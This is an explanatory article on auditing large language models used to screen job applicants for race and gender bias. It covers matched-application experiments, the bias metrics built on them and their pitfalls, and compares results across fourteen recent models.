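# Measuring hiring bias in large language models across cultures and languages

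## Language models as recruiters and the matched-application experiment

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Employers with more applications than their staff can read have begun to use these models for initial screening. The model receives a job advert and a résumé, and returns a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. To test whether that output changes with the applicant's apparent gender, ethnicity, caste, age or origin, researchers use the correspondence experiment, a method social scientists had used on human employers for decades. They submit applications with equivalent qualifications but different signals of identity, usually names, and compare the outcomes.

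It is hard to know how many employers screen this way. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed its profession in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) The share that uses a language model to assess applicants is probably a good deal smaller, because the figure covers every kind of AI and recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews. Still, SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common recruiting uses.

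### From text predictor to screening tool

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. The result is called a base model. If it is given a résumé followed by a question, it may produce another question, because that is also a plausible continuation. The second stage, post-training, makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, typically through further training on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. The assistants that companies sell have all gone through post-training.

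The employer then supplies a prompt containing the instructions, the advert, the applicant's papers and the required answer format. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that older screening software learned from past applications that people had already rated, whereas a language model can rate candidates from a general description of the task. So a language model's biased rating need not come from the employer's own past decisions.

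The simplest screening task is to judge one résumé at a time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study cast each model as a hiring manager, showed it one job posting and one candidate, and told it to "decide whether to advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)". The model could answer only "yes" or "no". Other employers might want a score, but a scale from 1 to 5 is coarse enough that a model with a slight preference for one group can still give both groups the same score.

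Asking a model to choose between two résumés rules out ties but allows position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of the order in which candidates appear. Ranking a whole pool has the same weakness, and each applicant's rank also depends on who else applied. Rating an interview transcript gives the model far more information, including turns of phrase that may hint at the speaker's identity. The scenario is everything the model receives apart from the identity signal, and a gap measured in one scenario may shrink or change sign in another.

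### The experiment on human employers

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) supplied the template for most of this work. In wage and employment surveys, two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to an employer, who sees more. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews instead, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan used fictitious résumés, which avoid both problems.

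The two economists took real résumés from job-search websites and altered them enough to protect their owners. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other, then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not see these names as African-American, although the birth records showed they were distinctively so. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry an African-American-sounding name.

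Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% led to a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. The callback gap, meaning one group's selection rate minus the other's, was 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a White-sounding name needed to send about ten applications to get a callback, while one with an African-American-sounding name needed to send about fifteen. Eight more years of experience on the résumé would have made up the difference.

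That average includes the 83% of adverts where nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the White-sounding names at 8.4% of adverts and the African-American-sounding ones at 3.5%. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding ones, a rise too small to tell from chance. Testing a screener on a single level of résumé quality would miss this kind of difference.

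Kline, Rose and Walters set the modern human benchmark in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, aiming for four Black–White pairs per vacancy, and recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. With statistical controls, the gap is 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues, who modelled their test on this experiment, quote the gap as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues report 2.1 as their main result, so it is the better figure to compare with a language model's.

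The two experiments found fairly similar racial gaps in percentage points. Relative to the Black contact rate, the gap fell from 50% in the older study to 9% in the newer one, largely because the large firms contacted many more applicants overall. Kline and colleagues also had enough data to examine individual companies. The most discriminating fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but companies differed widely, with some favouring men and others favouring women. There can therefore be substantial discrimination in both directions even when the average gap is near zero, and the same applies to averages over models or job types.

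Researchers have run similar experiments outside the United States. A 2021 review by Quillian and Midtbøen, cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 140 studies in 30 countries and found that ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

### The same experiment on a model

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models in early 2024, using real applicants instead of invented ones. Through a public-records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and used software to transcribe the interviews. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use an algorithm to evaluate applicants.

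1. They removed each applicant's name, college, title and third-person pronouns, along with details that might contradict a new identity, such as a mention of a husband or of ethnic background.
2. They rebuilt every application eight times, as a woman and as a man from each of four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. Each version got one of twenty full names for its group, which they had selected from North Carolina's voter file as the strongest signals of race and gender. It also got matching pronouns and one of three comparable Texas universities, picked at random.
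3. They checked that the signal registered by asking the models to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or produced nonsense.
4. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, and asked for a written summary, scores for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").
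5. They compared the average overall recommendation across groups, allowing for the fact that eight versions came from the same person.

The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, all in versions current on 1 April 2024. Newer models have since superseded all of them. The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above White ones, with smaller differences in Mistral's two models. These gaps were in the opposite direction from those among human employers.

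The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, dropped the written summary, left out the interview, added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. However, they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, so they did not test whether the pattern is as stable in the other seven models. A later version of the study covered eleven models and again found modest gaps, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. In that version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested that the tilt came from post-training, which developers use partly to correct biases. An experiment on finished models cannot establish whether this is right.

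The 2024 numbers are out of date as a measurement of today's screening tools, but the design is still useful, and in one respect it improves on the original experiment with human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé twice under two names, so they had to rely on averages over many different résumés. A model that starts afresh with each request can rate the same application under every identity, which lets researchers measure the within-pair difference, or the gap between two scores for one résumé. The experiment is less realistic, however, because nobody in Texas gained or lost an interview because of these ratings.

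### What a name carries

If two applications are identical except for the name, nothing else in them can explain a difference in the scores a model gives them. Experiments with human employers assign names to résumés at random, so the résumés in each group are equally good on average. Both designs isolate the effect of the name, but they do not by themselves show whether employers or models respond to race or to something else that the name suggests.

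The most obvious alternative explanation is that employers were reacting to social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers of babies with each first name had finished high school. If class mattered, names with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each racial group. They drew slightly fewer, if anything. Aisha, at 77% of mothers, had a callback rate of 2.2%, while Latonya, at 31%, had 9.1%. This is limited evidence, because each group had only nine names, some with about 70 résumés apiece, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. It also leaves out the large class difference between the groups, with about 92% of mothers having finished high school for the White names and 61% to 67% for the African-American names. The results for home addresses are stronger evidence against the class explanation. If the names mainly signalled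 poverty, a better address should have narrowed the racial gap, but it did not. Kline and colleagues, with far more applications, also found no detectable difference in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex.

The matched-application method does not automatically transfer to language models, because their training data contains each name in many contexts unrelated to hiring. Keita and colleagues note that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." reveals marital status. Names also suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names were typical of babies born in the late 1970s, and Gao and colleagues still drew on that list in 2026, when a typical person with one of those names was about fifty. Since the Black and White names come from the same birth years, age alone should not produce a racial gap, but the test may be measuring how models treat middle-aged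 applicants. Outside the United States, migration history is often the harder problem. A Turkish surname on a German application may belong to someone whose grandparents moved to Germany or to someone who arrived last year, and an employer might draw different conclusions about their language skills and work permits.

One response is to add more identity signals to make the intended group obvious. Keita and colleagues combined names with pronouns, memberships, languages and gender-coded descriptions, and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. On average, the models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The added signals make the résumés more lifelike, but they also make the cause of this gap harder to identify, because the résumés described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the researchers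 tested the parts separately, name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. Even with the added signals, four models tested in a separate check correctly identified the White versions in only 8% of answers, compared with almost every time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. Most of the other answers for the White versions were that the group could not be determined.

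Unlike human readers, language models process text in fragments called tokens. A model may split a rarer name into more tokens, which can change its output for reasons unrelated to identity. It can also give different answers to identical prompts. Researchers therefore use many names per group, and careful studies also repeat some prompts unchanged to measure the random variation in scores.

### Outcome gap, bias and unlawful discrimination

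Gaebler and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 rate the 801 real applications unaltered. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often received a rating of 4 or above. These differences are rather imprecise, and they might reflect either bias or differences in the applicants' experience. Bias here means that the identity signal itself changes the rating, which can only be shown by comparing matched versions of an application with the same qualifications.

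The matched test can also miss bias. If an employer deletes all names before the model sees the applications, swapping names changes nothing and the system passes. But when the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a simple statistical classifier could still infer race and gender quite accurately from what remained. Those remaining clues could still lower an applicant's score.

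Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding, and countries differ in how they establish it. American law recognises both disparate treatment, where a protected characteristic influences the decision, and practices that look neutral but have disparate effects, such as a strength test that excludes many women. Kline and colleagues say that an employer whose callbacks depend on perceived race has nominally broken the Civil Rights Act whatever the motive, but they doubt that a correspondence experiment alone would win a lawsuit. A laboratory test of a model is even further from proving unlawful discrimination, because no employer has made a decision. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did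 not decide whether those claims were true. The European Union's AI Act instead classes recruitment systems as "high risk" and imposes checks on them without requiring proof of harm.

The groups that need testing vary too. American federal law covers race, colour, sex, religion, national origin and age (40 and over). A 2020 Supreme Court ruling extended its ban on sex discrimination to sexual orientation and gender identity. The law does not name caste, which an Indian surname can reveal. Even within the United States, the usual four racial categories leave people out. Keita and colleagues point out that model studies seldom include Arab applicants, although field experiments have documented discrimination against them.

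### Four meanings of "across cultures"

Researchers who take the experiment "across cultures" may be changing any of four things.

The prompt language is the language of the model's instructions, which can differ from that of the résumé. Gaebler and colleagues did not test the effect of changing it. They had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back to get new wordings, but the screening model received the resulting prompts in English.

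Researchers can also keep the English prompt and the Texas job but replace the Hispanic and Black names with those of other groups, such as Turkish or Dalit names. They then need new evidence on what local people and the models associate with each name.

Countries also differ in their hiring customs, such as whether a résumé carries a photograph or a date of birth and what counts as a worrying gap between jobs, and in which jobs exist. Localisation goes beyond translating the words by adapting names, format, roles and norms to a country. The switch from Texas to West Virginia was a very small example of localisation.

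The models may also come from different countries. The eight models in the 2024 set came from two American developers and one French one, Mistral, whose models showed the smaller gaps. This is weak evidence that developer origin matters, because there were only two Mistral models, they were among the less capable in the set, and another company had done their post-training.

Researchers tend to make these changes together. For example, a researcher might translate the Texas test into Japanese, give the applicants Japanese names, rewrite the résumés in the Japanese format and run the test on a Japanese model. If the gap then disappears, the researcher can't tell from the result which of the four changes removed it.

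## Turning hiring decisions into a measure of bias

A correspondence experiment on a language model can produce tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers, scores or choices between candidates. Researchers reduce these to a few numbers per model, and whether the model looks biased can depend on which numbers they choose.

### The callback gap and the ratio of selection rates

For yes-or-no answers the simplest measure is the callback gap:

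callback gap = % of group A's applications selected − % of group B's applications selected

Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a positive number favours White names. One of their models was DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, which judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. In 985 pairs it said yes to the White-named profile and no to the Black-named one. In 1,234 pairs it did the reverse. The other 21,805 pairs got the same answer twice, so they add equally to both rates and drop out of the subtraction:

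(985 − 1,234) ÷ 24,024 = −0.0104, or −1.04 percentage points

The minus sign means that the model favoured Black names. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers. If race made no difference, those 2,219 pairs should split about evenly, but they split 985 to 1,234. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tries.

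Because the callback gap is a net figure, it misses changes that cancel out. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, also from August 2025, had a gap of −0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet its answers differed between the two names in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), compared with 9.2% for DeepSeek. Some of those differences may be random variation, which a design can't separate from the effect of the name unless it repeats tests with the same name.

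American regulators divide the two rates instead of subtracting them:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, where a hiring practice screens out one group much more than another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows federal guidance and also requires the difference to be statistically significant. The callback rates in the 2004 experiment on human employers give a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold, while the contact rates in the 2022 experiment give 0.92, which is above it.

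The gap and the ratio can rank two models differently. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, accepted 91% of Gao and colleagues' profiles and favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 44% and had a gap half that size in the opposite direction, but the ratio is about 0.98 for both models. A two-point gap can break the four-fifths rule only if the most-selected group's rate is under 10%.

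The ratio also doesn't show how rejections are distributed between groups. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10% of the Black-named profiles and 8% of the White-named ones, so a Black-named applicant was about a quarter more likely to be rejected. A screener that passes nearly everyone will satisfy the rule almost regardless of whom it rejects.

### Scores and head-to-head choices

If the model gives scores, researchers can average the within-pair differences over all résumés. An average in points is hard to compare between a five-point and a hundred-point scale, so many researchers standardise it:

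d_z = average within-pair difference ÷ standard deviation of the within-pair differences

The standard deviation describes how much the differences vary from one résumé to the next, so d_z measures their consistency more than their size. If women lose an average of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, d_z is 0.1 when the differences have a standard deviation of 1, but it rises to 1 when the standard deviation is 0.1. The average loss is the same in both cases, so d_z is informative only alongside the average in points. It is also easy to confuse d_z with the ordinary Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores themselves and is usually smaller, because two scores for the same résumé tend to be close together.

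When the model has to choose between two candidates, the usual measure is the win rate:

win rate = number of times the group's candidate wins ÷ number of valid choices

If a model has no preference between two groups, each group's win rate is 50%. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used this measure on 22 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since superseded. Thirteen of the models first wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Rozado then gave each of the 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked it to pick the better candidate. Rozado repeated each comparison with the names swapped, so that each CV appeared under both names and the man and the woman each came first once.

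The models chose women in 56.9% of the 30,690 valid choices. The difference was statistically significant in all 22 models and in every profession except carpenter, where the models also chose women more often, but not significantly so.

Rozado also had the models score the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher, but by a negligible amount (Cohen's d of 0.09), and no individual model showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. A forced choice between two similar candidates turns even a slight preference into a win, so a 57% win rate doesn't imply a callback gap of 14 points. An employer would get the full effect by asking the model to pick between two finalists, but might notice almost nothing if the model scored applicants separately.

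### What a cutoff does to a small difference

Most employers care more about who makes the shortlist than about the score. The number of places a group loses because of a small score difference depends on where the cutoff falls. The table below shows an invented example in which scores follow a bell curve and women score, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation lower than men.

| Cutoff | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap (points) | Ratio |
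|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the men's average | 84.1% | 81.6% | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| At the men's average | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above | 15.9% | 13.6% | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The percentage-point gap is largest at the middle cutoff, where many applicants are close to it. The ratio of hiring rates keeps falling as the cutoff rises, so only the strictest employer breaks the four-fifths rule, even though its percentage-point gap is the smallest in the table.

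The effect can be more abrupt if a model gives many applicants the same score. Say that 40 résumés out of 100 get 75 under a man's name and 74 under a woman's. With a cutoff of 75, all 40 miss the shortlist only under the woman's name. With a cutoff of 70 or 80, the one-point difference doesn't change any of these decisions. Researchers who know the employer's cutoff should measure the gap there, and those who don't can report it over a range of cutoffs.

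### Averages that hide opposite effects

*Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 study in PNAS, shows both the effect of a cutoff and a more serious problem with averages. It used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. According to a Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), the researchers had models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, varying only the applicant's gender. They then asked models to rate the applicants and suggest a salary.

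In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male applicants, which made them 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they had an advantage of about the same size. Across all occupations, the difference almost disappeared.

These gaps have two sources. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, which is bias in the sense of a within-pair difference. The models had also written different résumés for men and women. Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues, and a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references. A test that only swaps names on finished résumés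 would miss the second source. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) adds that the experiment did not follow any real hiring decisions.

Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, in comments published in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), argues that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It is probably only part of the reason. The models Rozado tested also leaned further towards women in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48), but they still favoured women in male-dominated professions, so there was little to cancel out. The two studies agree that the gender makeup of an occupation matters, but they disagree about the models' baseline preference between men and women. The disagreement could come from the newer models, from the résumés that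 differed by gender, or from Rozado's forced choices. Carrasco Farré's advice that auditors test each occupation separately applies in any of these cases.

Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem in real hiring data. They studied pymetrics, whose screening algorithms are not language models. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

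Pooled over all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest, above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team's plain-language account, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, which could look like equal treatment when the results are averaged.

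The positions that failed the test received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI gives this as 26% of Black *applicants*, but the paper's figure is for applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Bommasani and colleagues argue that American guidelines already call for testing each job separately, and they note that the official guidance on New York City's hiring-algorithm law doesn't address the difference between pooled and separate ratios.

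The pymetrics figures are ratios between different groups of real people, so unlike a name swap, they cannot show that race itself changed anyone's score. The models scored people only on how they played the games. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers think this makes their count of affected positions too low, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. In the same data, they found more systemic exclusion, where every algorithm rejects the same person, than would occur if the algorithms' decisions were independent.

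Averaging across race or gender, like averaging across occupations, can hide opposite effects. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that reported one average for gender and another for race could miss which group was at a disadvantage.

### Sources of error

#### Position, ties and refusals

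The 22 models Rozado tested chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Of these, 21 had a significant bias toward the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the second more often.

The preference for the candidate listed first was about twice as strong as the preference for women. Since women came first in half the prompts, the two averages imply that the models chose women about 70% of the time when they came first and 43% when they came second. If Rozado had always put the woman second, the same models would have appeared to favour men.

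Showing each pair in both orders keeps order from skewing the average, but order can still decide individual cases. A model that always picks the first candidate would score exactly 50% on gender but be useless for hiring. An employer can guard against this by asking the model about each pair in both orders and treating contradictory answers as a tie.

Labels can cause a similar problem. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. The difference disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between the two groups. Without that check, the result could have been mistaken for a preference for men based on hidden clues in the CVs, even though the CVs themselves were not gendered.

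Conversely, ties on a coarse scale can hide a real preference. Researchers can report how many pairs tied, use a finer scale, or collect both scores and choices as Rozado did.

Refusals and unusable answers matter if they are more common for one group. If a model refuses to assess 2% of Black-named applicants and no White-named ones, dropping the refusals hides a difference that could keep people from getting interviews. Rozado dropped about 0.4% of answers, too few to change the main result. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) discarded more in *Bias in the Tails*, but they checked the rate for each group and found that it ranged only from 4.03% to 4.10%. Researchers can also count refusals as rejections and check whether the conclusion changes.

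#### Randomness and wording

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely word. Rozado drew a random temperature for each pair of CVs and used it for both orders of the pair. Even at zero, the output can vary because of how the software and hardware carry out the calculations, so repeating some prompts unchanged is still worthwhile.

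The wording of a prompt can also change the result. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the women's win rate rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. In another test, one candidate in each pair had pronouns after their name. The candidates with pronouns won 53.0% of the time, and the pronouns helped both men and women.

The way gender was signalled made a larger difference in the PNAS study. When the researchers used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher ones. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré, who says from experience that many companies rely on this kind of instruction to correct bias.

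A result from a single prompt may reflect that prompt as much as the model. Rozado used several rewordings of each instruction, so one odd phrase is less likely to have produced the result. Reporting the gap for each wording would be more informative, because an average over wordings can hide opposite effects, just as an average over occupations can.

#### Many tests, different scales

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Testing fourteen unbiased models by that standard carries about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.36% for fourteen models. Two of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, do not meet the stricter standard.

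The correction is severe when there are hundreds of tests. Bommasani and colleagues, like Rozado, instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. It reduced the share of pymetrics positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Some correction was clearly necessary, because the rule always compares a group with the best-performing group, which sometimes did best by luck. The uncorrected test also flagged 1.9% of positions for adverse impact against White applicants. But the researchers point out that the uncorrected figure may matter to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

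Models also use the same scale differently. Given the same instructions, the models in Gao and colleagues' study approved from 13% to 91% of profiles. A lenient model and a strict one can have the same underlying preference but very different callback gaps. If the models give scores, a researcher can compare which applicants are in each model's top 10%. This is a fairer way to compare models, but it may not reflect what happens to applicants if the employer accepts everyone the model approves.

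#### Repeated names, résumés and adverts

When an experiment reuses the same adverts and names across 24,000 pairs, the pairs are not independent evidence. Gao and colleagues used each advert for four pairs. To allow for this, they resampled whole adverts 2,000 times and measured how much the gap varied. This accounts for the repeated adverts but not the repeated names.

A mixed model with crossed random effects, a statistical model fitted to the results, can handle both at once. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the identity signal, adjustments for the particular résumé, advert and name, and leftover noise. "Crossed" means that each résumé appears with many names and each name on many résumés, so the model can separate the effect of a weak résumé from that of a name that tends to score low.

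Suppose the Black-named applicants share ten names and the language model scores one of those names very badly. A simple average over thousands of answers would make the result look like solid evidence about Black names in general. The mixed model accounts for there being only ten names and widens the margin of error. It can also let the effect of identity differ between occupations and estimate how much it varies, which would reveal the kind of cancellation in the PNAS study. With very few names, it can't estimate well how much scores vary from name to name, and adding names helps more than adding prompts.

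### Looking beyond the average

All the measures so far compare averages or rates. *JobFair* (2024), a framework for testing gender bias, calls differences in these "level bias" and distinguishes them from "spread bias", where one group's scores vary more than another's. It notes that few studies of language models look for spread bias. If women's scores had the same average as men's but varied more, more women than men would pass a very high cutoff and fewer would pass a low one.

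Nghiem and colleagues looked for a different problem that averages miss, where changing the name greatly changes a few applicants' results without favouring any group overall. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés from standard American job descriptions, matched them with real job adverts and gave each one eight names, for men and women from four racial groups. Four models that have since been superseded (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) produced nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth on their fit for the job.

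The team ran every prompt twice with the same name to see how much the summaries varied without a name change. They then measured how subjective the fourth sentence was and how strongly it presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative. For each model, they set a threshold at the difference that only 5% of same-name comparisons exceeded, then counted how often changing the name produced a larger difference.

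On average, the names barely affected the summaries' length or emotional tone. But in the three open models, large changes in the fourth sentence were more common when the name changed than when it stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini showed little or no such increase. In one example, Llama wrote that an applicant for a chief executive's job had "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but that the same applicant's experience included "staff management" when the name was a Black man's.

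To find out whether this could affect hiring, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They measured how often two versions of the same applicant ended up on opposite sides of a cutoff. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the flip rate is:

flip rate = *k* × (8 − *k*) ÷ 28

The 28 is the number of possible pairs among eight versions. The rate is zero if all eight pass or all eight fail, and 57% if four pass. At a cutoff of 6, using summaries written by Gemma, the average flip rates were:

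| What the scoring model saw | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models scored the résumés directly, some groups did consistently better than others. When they saw only the fourth sentence, the differences between groups became negligible, but individual applicants' results depended more on the name. The change would have looked like an improvement in a standard audit of group averages.

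How much of this instability comes from identity is less clear. Between 72% and 88% of the cases where changing the name had a large effect were also unstable when the researchers reran the prompt with the same name. So the names mostly amplified existing variation, and some of the flips would probably have happened even if the name had stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers run each summary twice and send the unstable cases to a human. This doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender, but it would miss the 12% to 28% of name-sensitive cases that were unstable only when the name changed.

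## United States: one set of applications put to many models

Studies of hiring bias usually differ in their résumés and prompts as well as their models, so differences between the models may not explain conflicting results. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same applications to all fourteen models they tested. They took 6,007 real American job postings from a database run by Revelio Labs, a labour-data company. They picked entry-level jobs by words in the title, such as "coordinator" or "assistant", and copied the mix of large firms in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each posting, they created four pairs of fictitious profiles. Both profiles in a pair listed the same schools, grades and past jobs under different names. After dropping incomplete postings, they had 24,024 Black–White pairs. In an extension on gender, thirteen of the models judged 48,048 pairs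 of a man and a woman.

### What stayed the same and what could not

Every model received the same instruction, job facts and profile, in the same format. The researchers set the temperature to zero for all the models and used one rule for reading the answers. The job facts were only the firm, job title, location and posting date. The text of the advert was not included, so the models had to infer from the title what the employer wanted.

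Other conditions were harder to equalise. Gao and colleagues accessed the models through three hosting services, and hosts can run the same open model at different levels of numerical precision. Each model has its own format for combining instructions with a question, and a developer or host can add instructions that outsiders don't see. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, they switched this off and limited output to 16 tokens, compared with 200 for models that don't reason. An employer who leaves the reasoning on is therefore using a somewhat different screener from the one tested.

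Something besides the names seems to have changed between the two tests. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and GPT-4o-mini went from 48% to 57%, although the postings and the type of profile were the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the shift. Each gap compares answers within a single test, so the shift doesn't necessarily bias it, but GPT-oss-120b's racial gap probably deserves less weight than the others.

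### The gaps by model and date

In the table, a positive number means a gap in favour of White applicants or men, and a dagger marks a gap that remains significant after correction for the number of models. The approval rates come from the race test.

| Model | Release | Approved | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12† | +1.92† |
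| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80† |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61† | −1.85† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01† | −0.84† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70† | −0.41† |
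| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no data |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04† | −0.63† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67† | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60† | −0.67† |

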